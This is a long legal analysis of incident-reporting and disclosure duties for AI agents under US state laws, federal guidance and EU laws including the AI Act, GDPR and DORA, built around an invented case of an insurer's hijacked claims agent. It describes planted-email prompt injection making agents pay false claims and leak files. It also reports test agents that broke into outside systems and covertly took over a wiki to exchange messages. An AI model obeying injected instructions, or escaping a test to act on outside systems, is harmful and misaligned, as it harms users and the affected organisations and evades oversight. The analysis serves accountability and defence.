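The transparency report also lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. If the developer had warned against letting the model make payments without approval, the insurer could ask the vendor why it built an agent that does so. The vendor could reply that the insurer could have read the warning too.

Members of the public can report a suspected critical safety incident. New York's portal, which opened on 10 November 2026, is for developers' registrations and incident reports. The insurer could presumably file a report with a state, but officials are required to review only developers' reports and "may" review the rest. The form would be awkward to complete for an incident like the insurer's, because the filer must explain why the incident qualifies.

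California's law protects a developer's employees who are responsible for handling critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The provision doesn't cover telling a customer, so it wouldn't protect an engineer who called an insurer after discovering that planted emails could hijack its claims agents, though other laws might.

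Illinois also requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of each report. In the engrossed bill, the audit covers the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, not the separate section on incident reporting. A framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could examine those procedures. The insurer might learn from a published audit that the developer its supplier relies on had weak controls. That would be useful when it renewed the contract but would not explain what happened that night.

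### The federal demand for disclosure

The federal government has called for broader disclosure than the states have, but it has not yet made a binding rule. In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". In a statement on 9 October, the task force called on companies to disclose incidents to the government, the entities involved and the public. The statement came after Anthropic revealed that its agents had, among other things, submitted visa applications to the State Department.

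The task force described reporting and fixing such incidents as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays accounts by Axios and Anadolu Agency. These accounts mention no sanctions or way of checking compliance. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports a warning that the task force would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, and calls the instruction the first binding message to the industry. "Binding" is probably too strong. A week later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

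The demand to tell the "entities involved" would help an affected outsider most. The visa incident injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, so a developer would not have to report it to California unless it involved the kind of deception the state laws describe. Under the federal statement, the developer should tell the State Department. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. None of the three state laws provides for help with repairs.

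It is less clear whether the insurer would count as an entity involved. The insurer was a victim of the incident, but an outsider caused it by attacking an agent that the insurer had chosen to use. The statement responded to developers' own agents, which they were running themselves. The insurer could ask its vendor and the developer to follow the same principle, but it could not enforce a task force statement in court.

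Federal guidance published a week after the statement is more precise. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the federal standards institute, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices on 16 October concerning a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The insurer's claims agent followed an attacker's instructions, so its actions would not count as a control incident.

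The guidance is for companies that train and test highly capable agents. It recommends preserving model weights and the environments in which an agent was trained, tested or deployed, as far as an investigation needs them, which would make it easier to rerun an incident later. It also recommends sharing details with federal agencies voluntarily and, where appropriate, with the public as early as feasible. The guidance gives customers no right to information, but the insurer could make preservation a contract term.

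In November the task force moved from warnings to incentives. Press accounts disagree about who would benefit:

- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, quotes an unnamed official on a closed White House meeting. Officials there asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones.
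- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies that suffer attacks in which AI overwhelms their defences.

If Geller's account is right, businesses like the insurer could benefit, though the insurer would have to argue that an attack on its own AI agent belongs in the same category as an attack carried out by AI. The two accounts may describe parts of one policy. In both, the relief is from action by government agencies, so it should not affect the insurer's claim against its vendor. Neither account mentions requiring companies to inform their customers in exchange for leniency. Agencies could add that condition, for example by offering relief only to a developer that had already told the customers involved.

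The remaining federal plans rely mostly on voluntary action by the companies. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. They have since promised to set up internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*. They also want an independent committee that will assess their compliance with the accord to meet by 31 January 2027. These arrangements may help developers learn more about their own systems. But the auditors and the committee will examine the companies' controls, and the published plan doesn't give customers access to their findings.

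The task force has 120 days from its creation to send the president recommendations, so they are due around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton says reporting is a central priority. The recommendations could turn the October demand into a proposed legal duty to notify affected organisations, or they could drop that notification and keep only reports to government.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would have developers report to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws. Changing who receives the reports would not by itself help the insurer, which would also need a right to be told. Developers, however, could face one set of deadlines instead of three. California and New York can already accept compliance with a federal reporting standard if it is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and Illinois's engrossed bill has a similar provision. New York would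 still require a copy of each report.

If a federal law replaced the state rules but kept the high threshold and confidential reports, customers would have no more access to information than they do now. The law could also remove New York's power to require more publication, depending on how far it overrode state law.

### Why the reports are confidential

California's legislators exempted incident reports from public-records law on the ground that the reports might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A report describing how a planted email takes over an agent, for example, could help other attackers before the developer fixes the problem. Even a short description might be enough, since a skilled attacker may need to know only which model is vulnerable and roughly how.

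The other reason is candour. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies report less when they fear exposure. According to Bloomberg's account of the November meeting, a similar reason for limiting liability is that the old enforcement standards may discourage companies from sharing important information. Clayton has called for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and industry.

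The argument that secrecy makes developers more candid is weaker for the first report than for later disclosures. A large developer must file the first report or risk a fine, and that report contains only a few facts. Secrecy matters more when a developer is deciding whether to send an amended report, admit a design mistake or describe a near miss that it did not have to report. It is not known whether secrecy makes developers more forthcoming in those cases. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, and California's first anonymised summary is not due before 2027.

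Because the reports are confidential, customers may keep using a model that the state knows has failed badly. Suppose a developer reports that its model deceived the company's monitors in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The insurer would want to know before letting an agent on the same model make payments overnight. It could lower the payment limit or require human approval again without learning any trade secret. Under the state laws, it would have to wait for an annual summary that might not identify the developer.

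The exemption limits only what the public can obtain from the government. A developer can still inform its customers and tell the insurer directly, but the laws leave that decision to the developer, which may fear claims or cancelled contracts.

Confidential warnings work better when an incident affects few customers. If it involved ten, the developer could give each a detailed account of what that customer's agent did. If the weakness affected every customer, a detailed warning would soon become public and reach attackers. The developer could then tell customers what to switch off and explain the technical cause after repairing the model. The insurer would get the information it needed most urgently, and attackers would learn less.

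OpenAI already notifies affected organisations separately from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company contacts an affected organisation once it is confident it has identified an incident. For findings from its continuing review of past incidents, it publishes a general account unless the organisation chooses to be named. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported making notification a legal requirement.

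But Lehane did not commit to a deadline. Singapore's minister for home affairs, K. Shanmugam, had said that his country and others wanted details immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. Lehane replied that some people want a deep analysis first and others want to know as soon as the company does. A developer could do both by sending the insurer a short warning first and its analysis later. If the developer waits until it is "confident", the agent may keep paying false claims in the meantime. Lehane's promise was to affected agencies and organisations, and he did not say whether that includes a business customer whose agent a stranger has hijacked.

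## The EU AI Act: reports to authorities and information for deployers

The EU AI Act, like the three American state laws, requires AI companies to report serious incidents to authorities. Unlike those laws, it also requires some providers to give information to the businesses that use their systems. These disclosure duties mostly cover high-risk systems, so they could help an insurer whose agent prices health insurance but not one whose agent pays claims. Most of the duties do not start until December 2027.

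### Which duties apply now

Developers of general-purpose models, which run chatbots and agents, have had duties under the Act since 2025. The European Commission has been able to investigate them, order corrective measures and impose fines only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and national authorities supervise other AI systems.

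The rules for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Software that prices health insurance is not part of a regulated product such as a machine, so the earlier date should apply to it.

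The Omnibus's effect on Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, is less clear. An online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still shows 2 August 2026 as the starting date, though its editors may not have updated it. The article also belongs to the Act's rules on monitoring systems after sale, not to its requirements for high-risk systems, so a lawyer could argue that the reporting duty already applies. But an authority would struggle to fine a vendor over a system that does not yet have to meet any high-risk requirement. In practice, vendors probably do not have to file Article 73 reports before December 2027.

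If the insurer's incident happened in late 2026, the Act would therefore treat the two versions of its agent almost the same way. The difference between them matters for incidents from December 2027 onwards and for contracts still running then.

### Reports about high-risk systems

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

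- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is far lower than the American one. A single death is enough, and an infringement of fundamental rights can count even if nobody suffers physical or financial harm.

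The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, in the country where it occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. A provider that does not have all the facts in time can file an incomplete report and add the rest later.

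After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The Commission's draft reporting template has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The final report must also give the definitive cause, so the authority could have much of the information the insurer wants. Article 73 does not require the provider or the authority to send any of it to the deployer.

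However, Article 73 does protect the evidence. Until the provider informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives software updates, new configurations, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files as examples of such changes. A vendor that wanted to repair its email filter the next morning would have to inform the authority first. The rule would help the insurer if it later needed to rerun the incident on the original software. The insurer could still stop the losses by switching the agent off, without changing the vendor's software.

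### The draft guidance on Article 73

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act* consultation notice, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one. The final version is less urgent now that the high-risk rules have been postponed. National authorities can publish their own advice in the meantime, and Spain's AI supervisor has published a guide on reporting serious incidents, described in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

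In the draft, the Commission interprets several parts of the definition narrowly. For fundamental rights, it would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. However, the legislators wrote "serious" or "serious harm" into the other categories but not this one, so a court could conclude that they meant to include smaller infringements.

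For property, the Commission asks whether the damage prevents the owner from using the property for its intended purpose, and suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That test suits a broken machine better than the insurer's payments to a fraudster, which have no purchase price. It is therefore unclear whether any amount of false claims would qualify.

The draft's approach to causation could also exclude the insurer's incident. Under the draft, an AI system causes harm if the harm would not have occurred without the system's failure. The harm can be indirect, as when a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a bank then refuses a loan. But the Commission would limit causation to cases where the deployer uses the system for its intended purpose or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The insurer used its agent as intended, and an outsider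 abused it. Language models are well known to be vulnerable to planted instructions, so the insurer could argue that the vendor should have foreseen the attack. The draft does not address such attacks.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. No single algorithm malfunctioned, so it is not clear that any provider would have had to file a report. A planted email that caused a small loss at each of many insurers could also go unreported. The category of widespread infringement would not make these cases reportable, because the Commission applies it only to events that are already serious incidents.

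### When the deployer finds the incident first

The insurer will often discover a problem before its vendor does. Article 26(5) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours in its draft guidance.

If the insurer cannot reach the vendor, the vendor's obligations pass to the insurer, adapted to its position. Under the draft, the insurer can treat the vendor as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. The Commission left a blank for further conditions and did not specify whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer.

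After the change of roles, the insurer would have to report the incident, investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action on software that it did not build and may be unable to inspect. It could describe the effects from its own records and switch the agent off, but it probably could not test why the vendor's filter failed. The draft gives it no extra access to the vendor's logs.

If the insurer takes a full day to notify the vendor and waits another day for an answer, it has 13 of the 15 days left to report an ordinary serious incident and no time left to report one with a two-day limit. The insurer would be safer calling the vendor within the first hour and starting its own incomplete report at the same time.

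Even when the vendor answers, the insurer may learn little. Under the draft, providers should respond to authorities within a reasonable time and at most 24 hours, but there is no similar limit for answering a deployer's questions. The insurer could list in its own report to the authority what the vendor has refused to explain. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving notice of a serious incident, and it can ask the vendor about these points, but it does not have to share the answers with the insurer.

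### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". These developers must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty already applies, whether or not a customer uses the model for something high-risk, so it could cover a failure of the insurer's claims agent as well as a failure of its pricing agent.

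The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for models. Developers can show that they comply with the reporting duty in Article 55 by following Commitment 9 in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A developer that has not signed may still have to report under Article 55, but it has not agreed to the Code's deadlines.

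act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out those deadlines. A signatory reports within two days if a critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days after a death, and 15 days after serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

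The cybersecurity category has no equivalent in the American state laws, which mostly cover only incidents involving death, injury or enormous losses. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the category includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. The theft of 2,000 policyholders' files through a hijacked agent is arguably a cyberattack, but the developer could argue that the attacker broke into the vendor's product, not its model. The developer might also never hear of the incident, since the vendor holds the account. If the developer did report it, the report would go to the AI Office and not to the insurer.

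The Code also covers events that caused no harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that "near misses" appear in three of the Code's measures but nowhere in the Act. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, reassess their safety framework and update their reports on a model. If a developer had seen the same planted email nearly succeed at another company, it would have reason to record the event and reconsider its safeguards, but the measures Hennis describes do not require it to warn the insurer.

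Signatories also recognise in the Code that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This makes it easier for a developer to report an ambiguous event, and means that the insurer could not treat the existence of a report as proof that the developer was at fault.

The AI Office can request documentation, evaluate models and demand corrective steps. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that these fines also apply to providing incomplete information. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September 2026.

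In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that Article 78(5) lets the EU share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. An American agency could therefore receive details of a European incident that a European customer never sees. They recommend that governments also be able to inform vulnerable companies where appropriate, because one software weakness can affect many of them. The insurer would benefit more from that power than from a stricter reporting deadline.

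### Did the laboratory incidents of 2026 have to be reported?

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' systems, and OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required the companies to report these events. The answer affects deploying companies because testing may reveal a dangerous weakness in a model before customers start to use it.

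The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The Next Web adds that Article 55's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and that OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model it had never released.

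MLex (2026) notes, however, that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Arnold and Llerena report that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. If Sol was on the market and contributed to the attack, OpenAI could not rely entirely on the other model being unreleased. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

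The exemption makes sense for a test that stays inside the laboratory and is hard to justify once an agent attacks a real company. But as written, it depends on whether the model is on the market, so a developer could reasonably argue that an escaped research model is still exempt. The Commission or a court will have to settle this.

The severity of the incidents is also disputed. The Hugging Face attack fits the Code's category of cyberattacks well. Hennis goes through the Act's definition and shows that the wiki is harder to place. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and published accounts do not indicate a breach of fundamental rights law or serious harm to property.

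Accounts conflict on which incidents OpenAI reported. The Next Web and Hennis say that it filed a report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later in September, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but neither the wiki incident nor an episode in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Remarks by the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, quoted in ABC Color, could explain the confusion. Asked about the wiki, he said that the Commission knew of the incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI, but in the quoted remarks he did not specify which incident the report covered.

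OpenAI's filing about Hugging Face does not prove that the company had a duty to file. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them voluntarily before going public. Hennis suggests that a company under public pressure over its secrecy has good reason to report more than the law requires. Euractiv, however, concludes from the unreported cases that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly.

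*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds, citing Euronews, that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. If Article 55 is found to cover escaped test models, the AI Office would learn about their weaknesses earlier. Hugging Face and other affected outsiders would still have to rely on the developer to tell them what its agents did.

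### What providers owe to deployers

The duties companies owe each other under the Act are more useful to the insurer than the reports to authorities. The table compares them, and its dates assume that the agent is not part of a regulated product.

| Article | Duty | What the insurer could learn | Who enforces it | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 | The provider builds in logging and gives instructions on reading the logs | Record | National authorities | December 2027 |
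| 19 and 26(6) | The provider and the deployer keep logs for at least six months | Record, from the logs it holds itself | National authorities | December 2027 |
| 20 | The provider tells deployers about corrective action and investigates with the deployer that reported the problem | Notice, and possibly the cause | National authorities | December 2027 |
| 25(4) | The provider has a written agreement with its component suppliers | Record and cause, but only through the vendor | National authorities; the parties to the agreement | December 2027 |
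| 26(5) | The deployer tells the provider about a serious incident | Nothing directly; the vendor gets notice | National authorities | December 2027 |
| 53(1)(b) | The model developer gives documentation to downstream providers | Background on the cause, through the vendor | AI Office | 2025 |
| 55 | The developer of a systemic-risk model reports serious incidents | Nothing | AI Office | 2025 |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | Nothing | National authorities | Probably December 2027 |

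Articles 12 and 13 address two of the problems the insurer faced in reconstructing what happened that night. The agent would have to produce logs, and the insurer would have instructions for interpreting them. A log entry that records only a claim number and an amount is much more useful if the instructions explain which step of the agent's work produced it.

But the duty to keep logs does not require anyone to hand them over. If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, it will presumably hold most of the logs, and the insurer will have only what the product lets it download. Six months is still much better than the 30 days after which a developer may delete its data, because the insurer would have time to negotiate with the vendor, involve an authority or go to court before the logs disappeared.

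Article 20 comes closest to giving the insurer an explanation. If the vendor corrects the system, it has to tell the companies that use it, so the insurer might learn of a faulty filter that another customer discovered. The vendor also has to investigate together with the deployer that reported the problem, so the insurer has reason to notify the vendor promptly and in writing. The vendor could still interpret cooperation narrowly, for example by asking for the insurer's records and sharing only its conclusion.

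Article 25(4) could help the vendor get information from its suppliers. A developer whose model runs inside a high-risk agent presumably counts as a component supplier, so its written agreement with the vendor could cover access to records after an incident. The insurer is not a party to that agreement, but before signing its own contract with the vendor, it could ask the vendor to show that the agreement with the developer covers incidents.

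The documentation that Article 53(1)(b) already requires describes the model in general, not the events of a particular night. It goes to downstream providers, the companies that build systems on the model, so in the invented case the vendor receives it. A European insurer that built its own agent on a developer's model, as Travelers did in the United States, would be the downstream provider and could ask for the documentation directly.

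If a supplier ignores any of these duties, the insurer depends mainly on public authorities. ABC Color puts the maximum fine for breaches of the high-risk rules at €15 million. The Commission has also introduced an online tool that lets users report suspected breaches of the Act, according to Financial Express. A complaint may lead an authority to investigate, but the authority will follow its own priorities. To get a court order requiring the supplier to release a log, the insurer will probably need a right under its contract or under national law, including product liability rules.

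### The claims agent and the pricing agent

Suppose that in early 2028, after the high-risk rules have started to apply, an attacker's email takes control of each version of the insurer's agent overnight.

The claims agent is not high-risk, so its vendor has no duty under the Act to build in logging, keep logs for six months, announce a repair or investigate with the insurer. The vendor can consult the developer's documentation, and the developer may have to report to the AI Office if it learns of the attack and considers it a serious cybersecurity breach. The insurer has no right to information from either company under these provisions, even though it has lost money and its customers' medical reports.

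The pricing agent sends out the 2,000 policyholders' files and overcharges 600 applicants for health insurance. The insurer can expect the agent to have produced logs, and it has instructions for reading them. If the insurer reports the problem, the vendor must investigate with it and tell it about any corrective action. These rights help the insurer find out which applicants paid too much and whether the vendor has fixed the fault.

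It is uncertain whether the pricing failure would also be a serious incident. One example in the draft guidance is a tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums for people with hereditary conditions without their consent. If the attacker's instructions had that effect, the insurer would have a strong case that the incident infringed fundamental rights. If the agent merely added a random amount to each premium, the case would rest mainly on the leaked files. The Commission looks for interference on a large scale but gives no number, so neither 600 applicants nor 2,000 policyholders clearly meets the test.

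Article 73(9) limits the reports of companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to infringements of fundamental rights. In the draft, the Commission applies this to credit scoring and insurance pricing because financial companies already report major technical incidents under the EU's rules on digital resilience. But the Act's wording refers to the provider, and a software vendor is not usually a financial company. The vendor might therefore have to report all four kinds of harm, while an insurer that built the same agent for itself would report only infringements of fundamental rights.

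The high-risk rules also require the insurer to keep its own logs and, under the draft's interpretation, to report serious incidents within a day. The insurer may have to take over the vendor's duties if the vendor does not respond. None of these obligations apply to the claims agent. An insurer that wants the same information about its claims agent can ask for it when negotiating the contract, and a vendor that sells both agents will have to build most of the logging for the pricing agent anyway.

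## Data protection, cybersecurity and financial rules that make suppliers inform customers

A deploying company's strongest rights to information come from laws on personal data, cybersecurity and financial services, which were not written for AI. These laws already cover many AI agents, including a claims agent that the EU AI Act does not treat as high-risk. Some require a supplier to tell its customer about an incident, and one lets an insurer send auditors to the supplier. Most apply only when an incident breaches security or exposes personal data, so an agent can do a lot of damage without triggering them.

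### Personal data breaches under the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the invented case, the insurer is the controller and the vendor is its processor. The developer is usually a further processor working for the vendor, because the policyholders' emails and files pass through the developer's model.

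Article 33(2) of the GDPR (*CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*) requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach. A vendor acting as a processor has this duty even if its contract doesn't mention it. The controller doesn't have to report a breach to the supervisory authority if it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but the processor has no such exception, so the vendor must tell the controller even about a leak it considers harmless.

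Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. The theft of the 2,000 policy files fits that definition. The insurer had allowed the agent to read the files, but nobody had authorised it to send them to a stranger, so the vendor cannot rely on the agent's valid credentials to deny that a breach occurred.

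Article 33(2) entitles the insurer to notice, but it needs Article 28 to get a record of what happened. Article 28 lists the terms that every contract between a controller and a processor must include. These terms require the processor to help the controller meet its security and breach-reporting duties, taking into account the information the processor has. They also require the processor to show that it complies with Article 28 and to allow audits. The insurer could use them to ask which files the agent opened, where it sent them and which safeguards were running. However, if the vendor deleted its logs after a week, it can truthfully say that it no longer has this information.

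A developer that discovers a breach must tell the vendor, which must then tell the insurer. Neither step has a deadline in hours. The vendor remains liable to the insurer if the developer fails to meet its data protection obligations. But a developer that keeps flagged conversations for its own safety monitoring may count as a controller for that copy. If the copy leaked, the developer would have to report the breach to an authority, and possibly to the people concerned, but might not tell the insurer.

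A vendor also can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The hijacked agent's requests may have looked like ordinary claims work, in which case the vendor would learn of the breach from the insurer.

### DORA's contract terms for financial companies

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies in the EU since January 2025. It covers banks, investment firms and insurers, but exempts the smallest insurers and small and medium-sized insurance intermediaries (EUR-Lex). It regulates their contracts with suppliers of ICT services, which are digital and data services provided on an ongoing basis and clearly include the vendor's agent.

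Article 30 requires every such contract to oblige the supplier to help the financial company when an ICT incident related to the service occurs, either for free or at a price set in advance. The article does not list what this help includes, so the insurer should specify in the contract that it covers logs and an explanation of the cause.

If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must go further:

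- The supplier must report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level.
- The insurer, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor must have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit.
- They must be able to copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations.

The supplier's other contracts must not limit these audit rights in practice, so a vendor could not refuse an inspection merely because it had promised the developer confidentiality. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. A vendor that runs many insurers' agents on shared servers would probably ask for this.

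A function is critical or important if its failure or defective performance would seriously harm the company's finances, services or legal compliance. An insurer's claims handling as a whole surely qualifies, but the work of an agent that pays only small claims might not. The insurer has to assess this before it signs the contract. If it classifies the agent's work as critical, it gets the audit rights, but it must also tell the supervisor about the planned contract and prepare an exit strategy.

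The insurer has these rights against its own supplier. DORA requires the insurer to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would hamper its monitoring, but Article 30 does not itself create a contract between the insurer and the developer. An insurer that builds its own agent on a developer's model is in a stronger position, because the developer supplies the ICT service directly and their contract must include the Article 30 terms.

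DORA's weakness is that it puts most of the burden on the financial company. If a supplier refuses the required terms, the insurer is the one with a non-compliant contract. In *3370* (2025), a question submitted to the EU insurance supervisor, EIOPA, a company complained that a critical supplier would not add the DORA terms unless the company paid for a "regulatory package". *Contractual agreement with ICT service providers* (2025), a similar question to the EU markets supervisor, ESMA, asked whether suppliers may charge just for signing. Both supervisors rejected the questions, so neither company got a ruling this way. Two complaints don't show how common the practice is, but they suggest that a large supplier can make even a mandatory term expensive.

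The insurer must also find the cause, because DORA requires financial companies to identify, document and address the root causes of ICT-related incidents. In the invented case, the vendor and the developer hold most of the facts that would reveal the root cause.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive on cybersecurity that member states implement through national laws. It covers larger companies in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and managed IT services. An agent vendor that runs its software for customers over the internet may count as a cloud provider. For financial companies, DORA takes precedence over NIS2, so NIS2 matters to the insurer mainly because of what its suppliers must tell it.

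Article 23, also on EUR-Lex, requires a covered company to notify the recipients of its services, "where appropriate", of significant incidents that are likely to adversely affect those services. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company itself, or considerable damage to others. The insurer's losses could count as considerable damage to others. But the vendor could argue that the incident did not affect its service, which ran normally all night, although the wrong person was using it. The phrase "where appropriate" also gives the vendor room not to notify customers.

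The rule on threats may be more useful. When a significant cyber threat could affect customers, the company must tell them what measures they can take and, where appropriate, about the threat itself. If the vendor saw the planted email succeed at another insurer on Monday, this rule could require it to tell all its customers to lower their payment limits before Tuesday. Under the directive, notifying an authority or customers does not in itself increase the company's liability, so the company has one less reason to delay.

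As with the AI laws, the authorities get a much fuller explanation than customers, who can be sure of a warning at most. A covered company sends the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month after that.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to authorities within 24 hours, with a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how users can protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for informing users, but if the maker is too slow, the national cybersecurity response team can inform them.

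The Act's main exclusion is software that customers use only as an online service. If the insurer reaches the claims agent through a website and the vendor runs everything, the Act probably does not apply. If the vendor also supplies a program that the insurer installs on its mail server, that program is a product, and the Act may also cover the vendor's own online functions that the program needs. The model, which the vendor rents from its developer, is harder to bring under the Act.

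Even for a product, the two companies could disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. The Act's definition includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to obey planted instructions is one. The vendor could reply that every language model has this tendency and that it can't file a report each time somebody exploits it. The insurer would have a better case if it could identify a specific flaw, such as a filter that ignored attachments.

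### Copies of data under the Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps the insurer get records rather than warnings. A customer that leaves a cloud service can take its exportable data, which includes the inputs, outputs and metadata from its use of the service but not material protected by the supplier's trade secrets or intellectual property. The agent's tool calls and their times arguably qualify, but the vendor's system prompt probably does not.

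This route is slow because the supplier may require up to two months' notice, and the switch can then take another 30 days or longer. By then, the developer may have deleted its copies. An insurer would also have to start leaving its vendor to use this route, even if it wants to keep the agent.

The insurer can use the Act's rules on unfair terms without leaving the vendor. These rules apply when one company imposes a term about data on another without real negotiation. A term that stops the customer from obtaining a copy of data it provided or generated during the contract is presumed unfair, and an unfair term does not bind the customer. The vendor could still argue that its own software, not the insurer, generated the log. Striking out the term also would not help the insurer if the vendor never stored the log.

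### American breach laws and securities disclosures

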